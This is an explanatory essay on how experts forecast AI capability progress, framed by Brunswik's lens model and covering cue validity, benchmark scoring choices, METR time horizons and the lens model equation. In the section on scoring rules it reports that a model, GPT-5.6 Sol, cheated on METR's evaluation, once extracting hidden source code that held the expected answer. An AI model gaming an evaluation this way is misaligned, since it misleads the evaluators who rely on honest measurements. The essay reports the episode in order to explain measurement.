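# How reliably experts forecast AI capability progress from uncertain cues

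## How an expert gets from cues to a forecast

Forecasting AI progress means using current evidence to estimate what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will reach a given level of ability. Forecasters have only indirect evidence, such as test scores, spending figures, release dates and company announcements, and all of it can mislead. Psychologists began studying this kind of inference in the 1920s and 1930s, and the terms they developed, along with a simple diagram called the lens model, fit the AI case well.

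### One question from late 2024

Suppose an AI researcher is answering AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* online in December 2024, while people in the field are arguing over whether the gains from ever larger AI models are "hitting a wall". For one question, the researcher must forecast the highest score that any AI system will have reached on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that people can compare AI systems. It consists of several hundred original mathematics problems, each of which typically takes a specialist hours or days.

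*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reprints the figures that respondents saw. At the start of December, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared the best score, 2%. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the organisers changed the best reported score to 24%, noting that it was unconfirmed.

The researcher also draws on knowledge beyond the scores, such as how quickly models solved earlier benchmarks and what the laboratories stand to gain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews respondents' written reasons, in which incentives come up repeatedly. Some expected fast gains on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, because laboratories tune their models for it and advertise the result. Many expected laboratories to keep quiet about high scores on Cybench, a set of problems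 from hacking competitions, because such scores look like evidence of a dangerous capability.

In psychologists' terms, the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 is the *outcome*, the quantity or event being forecast. (The lens-model literature usually calls it the criterion.) Everything the researcher consults is a *cue*, an observable but fallible indicator that she uses to infer the outcome. Besides benchmark scores, AI forecasters use training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, and time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, such as half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, regardless of how long the system takes.

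Benchmark scores from late 2024 show how cues can mislead. Binksmith and colleagues told survey respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but that was the best of five attempts at each problem, and the survey's rules counted only single attempts. The o3 score on FrontierMath came from OpenAI, which had commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, found that o3's highest score was closer to 18.7%. These scores all have some value, but a forecaster who takes them at face value starts from the wrong baseline.

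*Cue validity* is how strongly a cue is actually related to the outcome, and *cue weight* is how strongly it influences a particular expert's forecast. An expert can give a cue more or less weight than its validity justifies. The researcher might move her forecast a long way because of o3's jump even if such jumps have little to do with where a benchmark stands a year later, or she might ignore incentives that matter a good deal.

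Experts also differ in how much weight they give a cue, even when they agree about the cue itself. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast benchmark gains and still think human-level AI is a long way off, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. It considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, whose median date for such AI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for a wait of several decades. The benchmark score at the end of 2025, which is the outcome in the survey question, is only a cue in their disagreement.

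Measuring a cue's validity requires many cases. One benchmark over one year yields only one pair of scores, before and after, which is not enough to compute a correlation.

### The lens model

Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues set out the standard version of the diagram in *Brunswik's Lens Model*. A column of cues runs down the middle. On the left, the world is a single point, the outcome, joined to each cue by a line whose strength is that cue's validity. On the right, the judge is also a single point, the judgment, joined to each cue by a line whose strength is the cue weight. The lines look like light spreading from an object and coming together again behind a convex lens. An arc over the top joins outcome to judgment and represents *achievement*, the correlation between an expert's judgments and the outcomes over a set of cases. An achievement of 1 means that the judgments rise and fall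 exactly in step with the outcomes, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

Errors can arise on either side of the column. On the world's side, the same effect can have several causes. A FrontierMath score may rise because a model reasons better, because its developer paid for more attempts, or because its training data included similar problems, and the forecaster sees only the score. On the judge's side, people often judge identical cues differently the second time they see them. The cues also overlap. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to be correlated, perhaps because they all measure one underlying capability, so five rising scores provide much less evidence than five independent cues would.

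Fritz Heider, an Austrian psychologist, had the idea of the lens before Egon Brunswik. *Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik* (Wolf, 2003) traces it to a paper Heider published in 1926. Heider wanted to know how anyone perceives a distant object when only light reaches the eye. A lens brings the scattered rays from one point back together, and he thought perception must do something similar with the traces an object leaves on the senses. In 1930 he added that these traces are replaceable, in that the relation between object and experience holds steady while the signals that carry it vary.

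Brunswik, who knew Heider well, sketched his own version in 1934 and published the full diagram in 1952, crediting both of Heider's papers. He also studied perception, such as how people judge an object's size or distance from cues like its image on the retina. He used experiments and statistics, which had not interested Heider. He held that perception could never become foolproof, and Kaufmann and colleagues quote him as blaming this mostly on the unreliable links between objects and cues, and less on the perceiver.

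A perceiver who cannot trust any one cue does best to use several and let one substitute for another, which Brunswik called vicarious functioning. AI forecasters do this with benchmarks, partly because benchmarks saturate, meaning that systems approach the maximum score and their scores stop rising. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes how saturation makes it harder to compare the leading models by any single score. Epoch AI responded with an index that combines at least four benchmark scores for each model.

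Heider disliked what became of his lens. According to Wolf, he complained in notebooks published in 1988 that Brunswik treated cues as separate signals and just added them up, whereas Heider thought of perception as more like solving a puzzle. His objection has some merit, because an expert may read a jump in a score quite differently depending on how many attempts the model had, and a sum of separate weights misses that dependence. But the diagram doesn't require addition. Kenneth Hammond, the American psychologist who did most to keep Brunswik's work alive, came to regret his own emphasis on multiple regression, a statistical technique that predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of cues. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) reproduces a 1996 passage in which he wrote that nothing in the lens model makes regression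 the only option.

### Ten clinicians and 78 patients

In 1955 Hammond, a former student of Brunswik, became the first to use the lens model outside perception. His main example came from a study by his own student Todd, in which ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from the Rorschach test, where patients describe what they see in inkblots. The outcome was each patient's score on a standard IQ test. Kaufmann and colleagues say the clinicians judged from four Rorschach factors. Dhami and Mumpower, in a longer account, describe the four factors as the most valid cues, which the researchers used as predictors in their analysis. From that account, it is less clear that the clinicians saw only those four.

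The median achievement of the ten clinicians was 0.47. That could mean that the clinicians were mediocre or that inkblots reveal little about IQ. Hammond had also examined how the cues related to IQ, which helps distinguish the two explanations. A regression equation that predicted the IQ scores directly from the four factors reached a correlation of 0.479, so the typical clinician did about as well as the best weighted sum of those cues. Some individual clinicians, though, relied on cues that had no validity, and others neglected valid ones.

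When the clinicians also had the record of what patients had said during the test, the median rose to 0.64. This is well above 0.479, the limit for a weighted sum of four particular cues, so it was possible to learn more about these patients than that sum could capture. Similarly, any claim that AI progress is or isn't predictable depends on which cues are considered, and adding more might change the answer.

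Hammond also fitted a regression equation to each clinician's judgments on 39 patients, then used it to predict the same clinician's judgments on the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85, so a weighted sum of cues came close to reproducing the clinicians' judgments, however they actually reached them. The lens model equation, which Hammond and his colleagues introduced to the study of judgment in 1964, describes the task and the judge in one formula and separates the difficulty of the task from the skill of the judge.

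Hammond's paper also drew on a study that much of AI forecasting resembles more closely. Herring, another of Hammond's students, asked clinicians to judge from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. No objective measure of the response was available, so Hammond could compare a medic's judgments with a psychologist's but could not tell whether either was right. Forecasts that human-level AI will arrive in a given decade can't be checked either until that decade comes. Researchers can measure how closely the experts agree in the meantime, but experts who agree closely can all be wrong.

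### Who forecasts, and in what form

The clinicians were *domain experts*, people with professional knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. Studies of AI forecasting often compare domain experts with *superforecasters*, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* draws on a standing panel called LEAP, whose domain experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists the public as another group.

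Domain experts plausibly know of more cues and judge better which are valid, while superforecasters may be better at turning the cues they have into a sober estimate. But calling someone a domain expert or a superforecaster doesn't establish that they have these strengths. Understanding how a model works is a different skill from predicting how fast later models will improve, and a good record of forecasting elections may not carry over to AI benchmarks.

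Forecasters also have to give different kinds of answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus carried AI Digest's questions alongside the survey. For the FrontierMath question, forecasters give a number. Two other questions concern "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasters give a date for its arrival and a probability that its long-run impact will be extremely negative.

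Forecasts of a number, a probability and a date need different kinds of checking. With a number, one can measure how far off the forecast was. A forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so judging it takes a batch of similar forecasts, or someone else's forecast of the same event to compare it with. If a forecast names a year and that year passes without the event, the forecast was too early, but when the year is decades away there is little to check in the meantime.

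### Few cases and old cases

Hammond had 78 patients, and the connection between their responses to inkblots and their IQ presumably stayed the same from the first patient to the last. AI forecasters often have fewer cases to work from or cues whose connection to AI progress changes over time, and sometimes they face both problems.

Some outcomes that forecasters care about, such as an AI system helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, are rare or have never happened. A forecaster may have a sensible theory about which cues matter for these outcomes, but she has little or no record to test it on. She also gets little practice. In a 1965 experiment that Dhami and Mumpower describe, Todd and Hammond had people make 200 judgments in eight blocks. Some participants got feedback for each block on how the cues related to the outcome and how they were using the cues. They did significantly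 better than participants who learned only the right answers. Someone who forecasts a benchmark score once a year learns only one right answer a year, and the benchmark may saturate before she has learned five.

Other outcomes, such as benchmark scores, offer plenty of past cases because developers publish them with almost every release, but the old cases are misleading. *AI in 2025*, a review on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, dates the arrival of extensive training for step-by-step reasoning to September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview. The researcher with the FrontierMath question in December therefore had only about three months of such models to look at. She also had years of scores from earlier models, and had to decide whether their pace of improvement still applied. Participants in the laboratory studies that Dhami and Mumpower review were slow to make this sort of adjustment,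 though they did learn to follow changes in the relative importance of cues.

A forecaster predicting a rare event in a fast-moving field has few past cases to draw on, and conditions may have changed since they occurred. She can add older cases or events that are only loosely similar, but these are less likely to reflect current conditions. If she discards the old cases instead, she has even fewer to draw on.

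## Fixing the outcome and testing the cues

A forecaster's past cases only help if the outcome was defined the same way each time. "The highest score on a benchmark at the end of the year" is not a complete definition, because every score depends on choices the tester makes. A forecaster may have one set of choices in mind while the organisers score her forecast using another.

### Writing a question that can be scored

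A question about a benchmark must specify the version, the set of tasks, the harness (the software that passes tasks to the model and controls its tools and memory), the computing budget, the number of attempts, the closing date, and the source whose figure counts. Leaving out any one of these can change the answer.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations,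 using features that OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

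If a question had asked whether any system would pass 90% by the end of September, Astra's results would make the answer yes on one harness and no on the other. The reasoning setting matters a great deal on the Standard harness and hardly at all on the other. A spending limit is also not equivalent to a limit on reasoning, because on the Standard harness the run with the most reasoning cost the least.

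ARC Prize defends both harnesses. One compares models through the same minimal interface, and the other measures what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. Comparing scores across the two can mislead. Many outlets set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much Sol gained from keeping its reasoning and condensing its conversations. On the Standard harness alone, the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still large.

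How cheating is scored can affect the result even more than the harness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure Sol's time horizon and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts these attempts as failures, which is its standard practice, Sol's 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. A question about time horizons therefore needs a rule for scoring cheating, and another for resolving the question if the source publishes no figure it considers robust.

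Testers can also drop tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, and that the two models ran at different reasoning settings. On GDPx, a test of long work assignments from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), Astra moves into first place when the three fields in which safety filters held models back are excluded. A forecasting question about which company will have the best model on GDPx therefore has two defensible answers, unless it specifies which fields count.

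A forecast can also depend on the rules of the source that settles the question. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, decides when a problem counts as solved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, describes looking up the Clay institute's rules. At least two years must pass after publication, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, and Mayland answered 2%. His forecast for 2030 was 40%, so reading the 2% as doubt about AI's mathematical ability would be a serious mistake.

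Sources also revise their figures. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published horizons, so anyone writing a question that closed in February needed to state whether later corrections would count.

Some outcomes have no leaderboard or institute to settle them, such as which of LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios best matches AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, which it can score. But its first LEAP report presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the error.

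The share of a panel that chooses an outcome can differ widely from the chance of that outcome. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She should then expect a share of 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. That is her best answer only because the institute scores by squared error, which rewards stating the average of the possibilities. If it scored by absolute error, which rewards stating the median, she should say 20%.

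Few respondents probably worked this out during the survey, especially as the question ran to more than three pages. One, a superforecaster, later said that he had misread it. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the data couldn't be corrected along with the report. The institute had a decent reason to ask indirectly, because it wants to check the panel's accuracy later. But it could have asked for both the panel's share, for scoring, and the plain probability, to learn what the experts believe.

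### What the cues measure and when they arrive

Benchmark scores are the quickest of the numerical cues, because developers tend to publish them when they release a model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes out what goes into one. Slightly simplified, it is

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta;\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

where Y is the score, θ the model's underlying ability, b the benchmark, v its version, p the prompts and harness, r the computing budget, j the scoring procedure and ε random error. A forecaster wants to know θ and sees only Y. If p or r changes between two releases, Y can rise while θ stays where it was.

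The benchmark itself may also be faulty. Costa's record of benchmark histories includes corrections and findings of contamination, where test material has leaked into training data, for benchmarks including SWE-bench. Even small defects can matter near the top of the scale. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, one of their creators at METR (2026) points out that faulty tasks could hold every model's score at 98%, so a tester looking for 99% reliability would conclude that no model had achieved it. According to the same note, scores may also overstate a model's ability, because any task that a computer can grade automatically can also be used for training. Benchmarks can also saturate. When announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claimed 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier as well as the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

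Training compute measures what a developer put into a model, but better algorithms can produce the same ability with less of it, and a model can also improve by using more compute when it answers. For many leading models, no estimate of training compute is available. Costa found estimates for all 35 open-weight systems in the audit, whose parameters anyone can download, but none for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

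To estimate a time horizon, METR gives each model a suite of about 230 tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. As METR (2026) sets it out, the model's chance of completing a task is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same h and β, so it adds little independent information.

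Measuring time horizons is slow and imprecise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, and in mid-2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over twenty, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on its task suite. Most of the tasks involve software, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a screen and using a computer.

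Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks AI can handle, based on data OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. METR concedes much of this, since its tasks are tidier than real work and need less background knowledge. Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than forecasters' extrapolations implied, but that comparison covers only June to October 2026, a short time for judging a growth rate.

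METR has since tried to include messier work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account. In one task the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A forecaster who looked only at automatically graded tasks would have missed that weakness.

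Composite indices, such as Epoch AI's, smooth out the quirks of any one test and let researchers compare models evaluated on different tests. But they can't be calculated until enough scores are available, and they usually cover only models that outsiders can test. An index may therefore be accurate about public models but out of date about what exists. The blogger Zvi gives an example in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. From Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the company's internal models gives recent progress of roughly 1.9 times the earlier rate.

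Revenue measures what customers pay, which depends on prices and sales as well as on the models' ability. It also trails the technology, because customers need time to adopt a model and companies report revenue only after they earn it. OpenAI charges 20% less per token (a unit of text) for GPT-6.2 Astra than it did for GPT-6 Astra. If a customer switches and buys the same number of tokens, OpenAI's revenue from that customer falls, even though OpenAI says the new model is better.

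Experts' statements can arrive before any of these. Someone inside a laboratory may have seen a model that the public won't see for months. But outsiders usually can't check these statements, and the speaker may have a product to sell or a policy to argue for.

### How far the public record can test them

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found the public data too thin for the planned analysis. The resulting audit covers 62 systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Testing whether training compute is a valid cue for time horizon requires systems with figures for both. In Costa's sample, 43 systems have a compute estimate and 26 have a METR horizon, but only seven have both. None of the open-weight systems has a horizon, and most closed ones have no compute estimate.

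Seven systems are too few to show how good a cue compute is. If compute and horizon had a correlation of 0.8 across seven systems, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.97, so compute could be anything from a nearly useless cue to a nearly perfect one. Even this interval assumes that the systems are independent draws, and Costa notes that the seven cluster in time.

The audit also counts how many observations each source produced. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative observations. Costa squares each source's share of the total and adds up the squares, which gives 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, meaning the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally large sources. Even this figure may overstate how independent the evidence is. METR's 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems make exactly 52 figures, so its observations are apparently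 pairs, each read off a single fitted curve.

This is an extreme case of a general problem with correlated cues. Suppose a forecaster averages n equally noisy cues, and the errors in any two of them have correlation ρ. Her average is then as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent cues. Five cues whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and at 0.8 they are worth 1.2. With a correlation of 0.5 she could add cues forever and never get the value of two.

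The important correlation here is between the cues' errors. Two benchmarks may rise together because both track ability well, which makes both good cues. But if they rise because the developer trained on similar problems, or because a new harness helped with both, the second score contains the same error as the first. A forecaster learns more from a cue whose errors have different causes, such as a field study of people using the model at work, even if it is noisier.

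Revising a benchmark can also change the growth rate it measures. METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1 in January 2026. Costa compared the two on a logarithmic scale, using seven systems that METR had measured with both. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor, leaving growth rates unchanged. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. On that estimate, a model with twice another's horizon on the old suite has about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. If organisers used the new suite to score a growth forecast made on the old one, part of the measured growth would come from the revision.

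When METR (2026) released the new version, it found the same doubling time since 2019, 196 days, with either suite. But it hadn't remeasured the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both trend lines start from the same figures. The result is reassuring about the long-run trend, but much less so about comparisons between recent models.

The slope is uncertain. Costa calculates that a comparison of seven systems can reliably detect a difference from 1 only if it is about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take around 31 systems. The slope is reasonable evidence that the scale changed, but a poor conversion factor. In Costa's other comparison, of six systems on the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope depends heavily on how the analyst expresses the scores. It is 0.976 when they are converted to logits, a transformation designed for percentages,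 which suggests that MMLU-Pro merely shifted the scale. On the raw percentages it is 1.312, which suggests that MMLU-Pro stretched the scale.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint covering 62 selected systems, and it lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. Costa chose the systems partly to analyze compute and capability, which may partly explain METR's large share of the observations. Laboratories also hold private records that may be far denser. The shortage of systems with both figures is a more reliable finding because anyone can check the count.

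### Which cues forecasters use

Because there is so little data on how well the cues predict the outcome, researchers have mostly asked forecasters for their own judgment of the cues. The usual method is a conditional forecast, in which a forecaster gives her probability for the outcome, then says what it would be if she learned that a certain event had happened. The difference shows how much weight she says she would give that event.

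*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to look for better forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee named events that would change their estimate considerably and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The team turned these into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave a probability for each event and said how the answer would change their estimate of extinction risk.

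The team ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her forecast. It depends partly on how likely the event in question is. Suppose she puts the risk at 1% and would raise it to 10% if some event happened. If she thinks the event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, she expects to learn almost nothing by watching for it.

The researchers compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times more informative (p = .025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times more informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The highest-scoring question was about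 AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, and one about revenue from deep learning came third.

"Nine times more informative" means that eight people expected to change their minds more, so it measures cue weight rather than cue validity. The superforecasters may be giving revenue far too much or far too little weight, and nobody can check this against the outcome until 2100. A stated weight is also only a forecaster's prediction of how she will update. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up as questions resolve, from 2030, to see whether forecasters update as they said they would. That would test how well forecasters predict their own updates, but not whether the cues are valid.

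The popular questions were at a disadvantage in this contest because people often write and answer them out of interest in the events themselves. The superforecasters gave more weight to concrete harms, and the experts gave more to advanced capabilities and to whether AI systems had the right goals. But all the experts were highly worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of prior opinion.

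A pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question closer to capability progress. Eight experts and ten superforecasters forecast whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The survey measured progress by effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. For the speed to count as tripled, effective compute had to grow by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

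The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' 8%. When the forecasters had to suppose that AI had outdone human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. METR took this to mean that seeing AI succeed at such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. If so, judging by the medians, nearly all the movement would come from the superforecasters.

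Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a person about a day. Many of them already expected that to happen by 2027. Forecasters change their views little when they see a result they already expected, even if the cue is valid, so a small update in a survey like this doesn't mean that the forecaster thinks the benchmark is bad.

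The survey also asked about extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. When they supposed that progress had tripled in speed, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, and the gap remained. They seem to have given this cue about the same weight but started from very different estimates. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was tiny, some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and participants may have understood the central terms differently.

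The cues a forecaster describes may also differ from those that would explain her forecasts. In his interview, Mayland discusses a LEAP question about the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. He checked the definitions, read up on Waymo, looked at how other technologies had spread, and thought about regulation, manufacturing, accidents and Elon Musk. His median forecasts were 2.2% and 17.3%. Starting from the 0.27% share at the end of 2024 and doubling it every year gives almost exactly the same figures, 2.16% in 2027 and 17.28% in 2030.

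The other considerations may still have mattered. They may have persuaded him that doubling was a sensible rate, or they may have pulled in opposite directions and cancelled out. On the Millennium Prize question, Mayland says the biggest influence on his forecast was a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that they might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland's 40% for 2030 was about twice the panel's median, and he suspects that some of the others never saw the statement. If so, they had different cues from him, and anyone comparing only the final numbers would mistake that for a difference in judgment. Finding out how much weight a forecaster actually gives each cue requires many forecasts by the same person and a record of what she knew each time.

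## Separating the expert's skill from the difficulty of the task

An analyst who has such a record can estimate the forecaster's cue weights. The analyst can also compare her forecasts with what happened to estimate how much of her error comes from the way she uses the cues and how much comes from the cues themselves.

Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, each have an achievement of 0.45. Anna has poor cues but uses them nearly as well as anyone could. Ben has excellent cues but weights them badly. Replacing Ben with a better forecaster would improve the forecasts a lot, but replacing Anna would barely help. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch made the general point in 1964, in a passage that Kaufmann (2009) quotes in *Flesh on the bones*. They argued that without knowing the limits a task sets, nobody can say whether an achievement is good, compare it with achievement on another task, or explain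 it. They also worked out the lens model equation, which Tucker simplified the same year into the version that became standard.

### The lens model equation

Tucker's version is

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

To use it, the analyst runs two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the outcomes and one to predict the expert's judgments. *Predictability*, R_e, is the correlation between the outcomes and the predicted outcomes. *Consistency*, R_s, is the correlation between the judgments and the predicted judgments. *Matching*, G, is the correlation between the predicted outcomes and the predicted judgments, so it is high when the judgments depend on the cues in much the same way as the outcomes do. C is the correlation between the part of the outcomes and the part of the judgments that the regressions leave unexplained.

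Anna might have an R_e of 0.50, a G of 0.95 and an R_s of 0.95, while Ben has an R_e of 0.90, a G of 0.60 and an R_s of 0.84. If C is zero for both, each has an achievement of about 0.45. Anna could not exceed 0.50 with those cues, but Ben could double his achievement to 0.90.

The equation takes only a few lines of algebra. Write each outcome Y_e and each judgment Y_s as a prediction from the cues plus a residual, which is whatever the prediction misses:

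$$Y_e = \hat{Y}_e + \varepsilon_e, \qquad Y_s = \hat{Y}_s + \varepsilon_s$$

Least-squares regression chooses weights that leave the residuals uncorrelated with every cue. Both sets of predictions are weighted sums of those cues, so the residuals are uncorrelated with the predictions too. Multiplying out the covariance of Y_e and Y_s gives four terms, and the two that pair a prediction with a residual are therefore zero:

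$$\mathrm{cov}(Y_e, Y_s) = \mathrm{cov}(\hat{Y}_e, \hat{Y}_s) + \mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon_e, \varepsilon_s)$$

Rescaling the outcomes and the judgments to a variance of 1 each makes their covariance equal to r_a. Since R_e² is the share of the outcomes' variance that the regression explains, the predicted outcomes have a standard deviation of R_e and their residuals have one of √(1−R_e²). The same holds for the judgments, with R_s in place of R_e. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the two sets of predictions contribute G·R_e·R_s to r_a, and the two sets of residuals contribute C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²).

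The equation holds exactly for any set of cases, however the expert thinks, provided that both regressions use the same cues and cases. Stewart (1976), in *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation*, extended it to situations where the two regressions use different cues.

### What C measures

A positive C means that the expert tends to judge high when the outcome turns out higher than the cues implied. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give two possible reasons. The analyst may have omitted a cue that the expert used and that was related to the outcome, such as a remark from a friend at a laboratory about an unreleased model. Or the expert may be using the recorded cues in a nonlinear way that suits the task, such as discounting a high score when the model had many attempts.

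Some evidence supports the omitted-cue reading. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave the judges their cues and 0.13 when the judges had to find or work out the cues themselves. People who gather their own information presumably pick up cues that the researchers don't record.

An analyst can try to tell the two readings apart by adding terms to both regressions. If adding the product of score and attempts makes C disappear, the expert was combining those cues. If C instead disappears when the analyst codes and adds the laboratory rumours mentioned in the expert's written reasons, the rumours were the missing cue. Small samples make this difficult. With 60 cases and four cues, any C between about −0.26 and 0.26 is compatible with a true value of zero.

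C also captures only nonlinearity that improves the expert's accuracy. An expert who follows a complicated rule with perfect regularity, when the rule has no counterpart in the world, will have a C near zero and a low R_s, just as if she were guessing erratically. Calling R_s "consistency" is misleading in her case. Showing her some of the cases twice would reveal the difference, because she would give the same answer each time.

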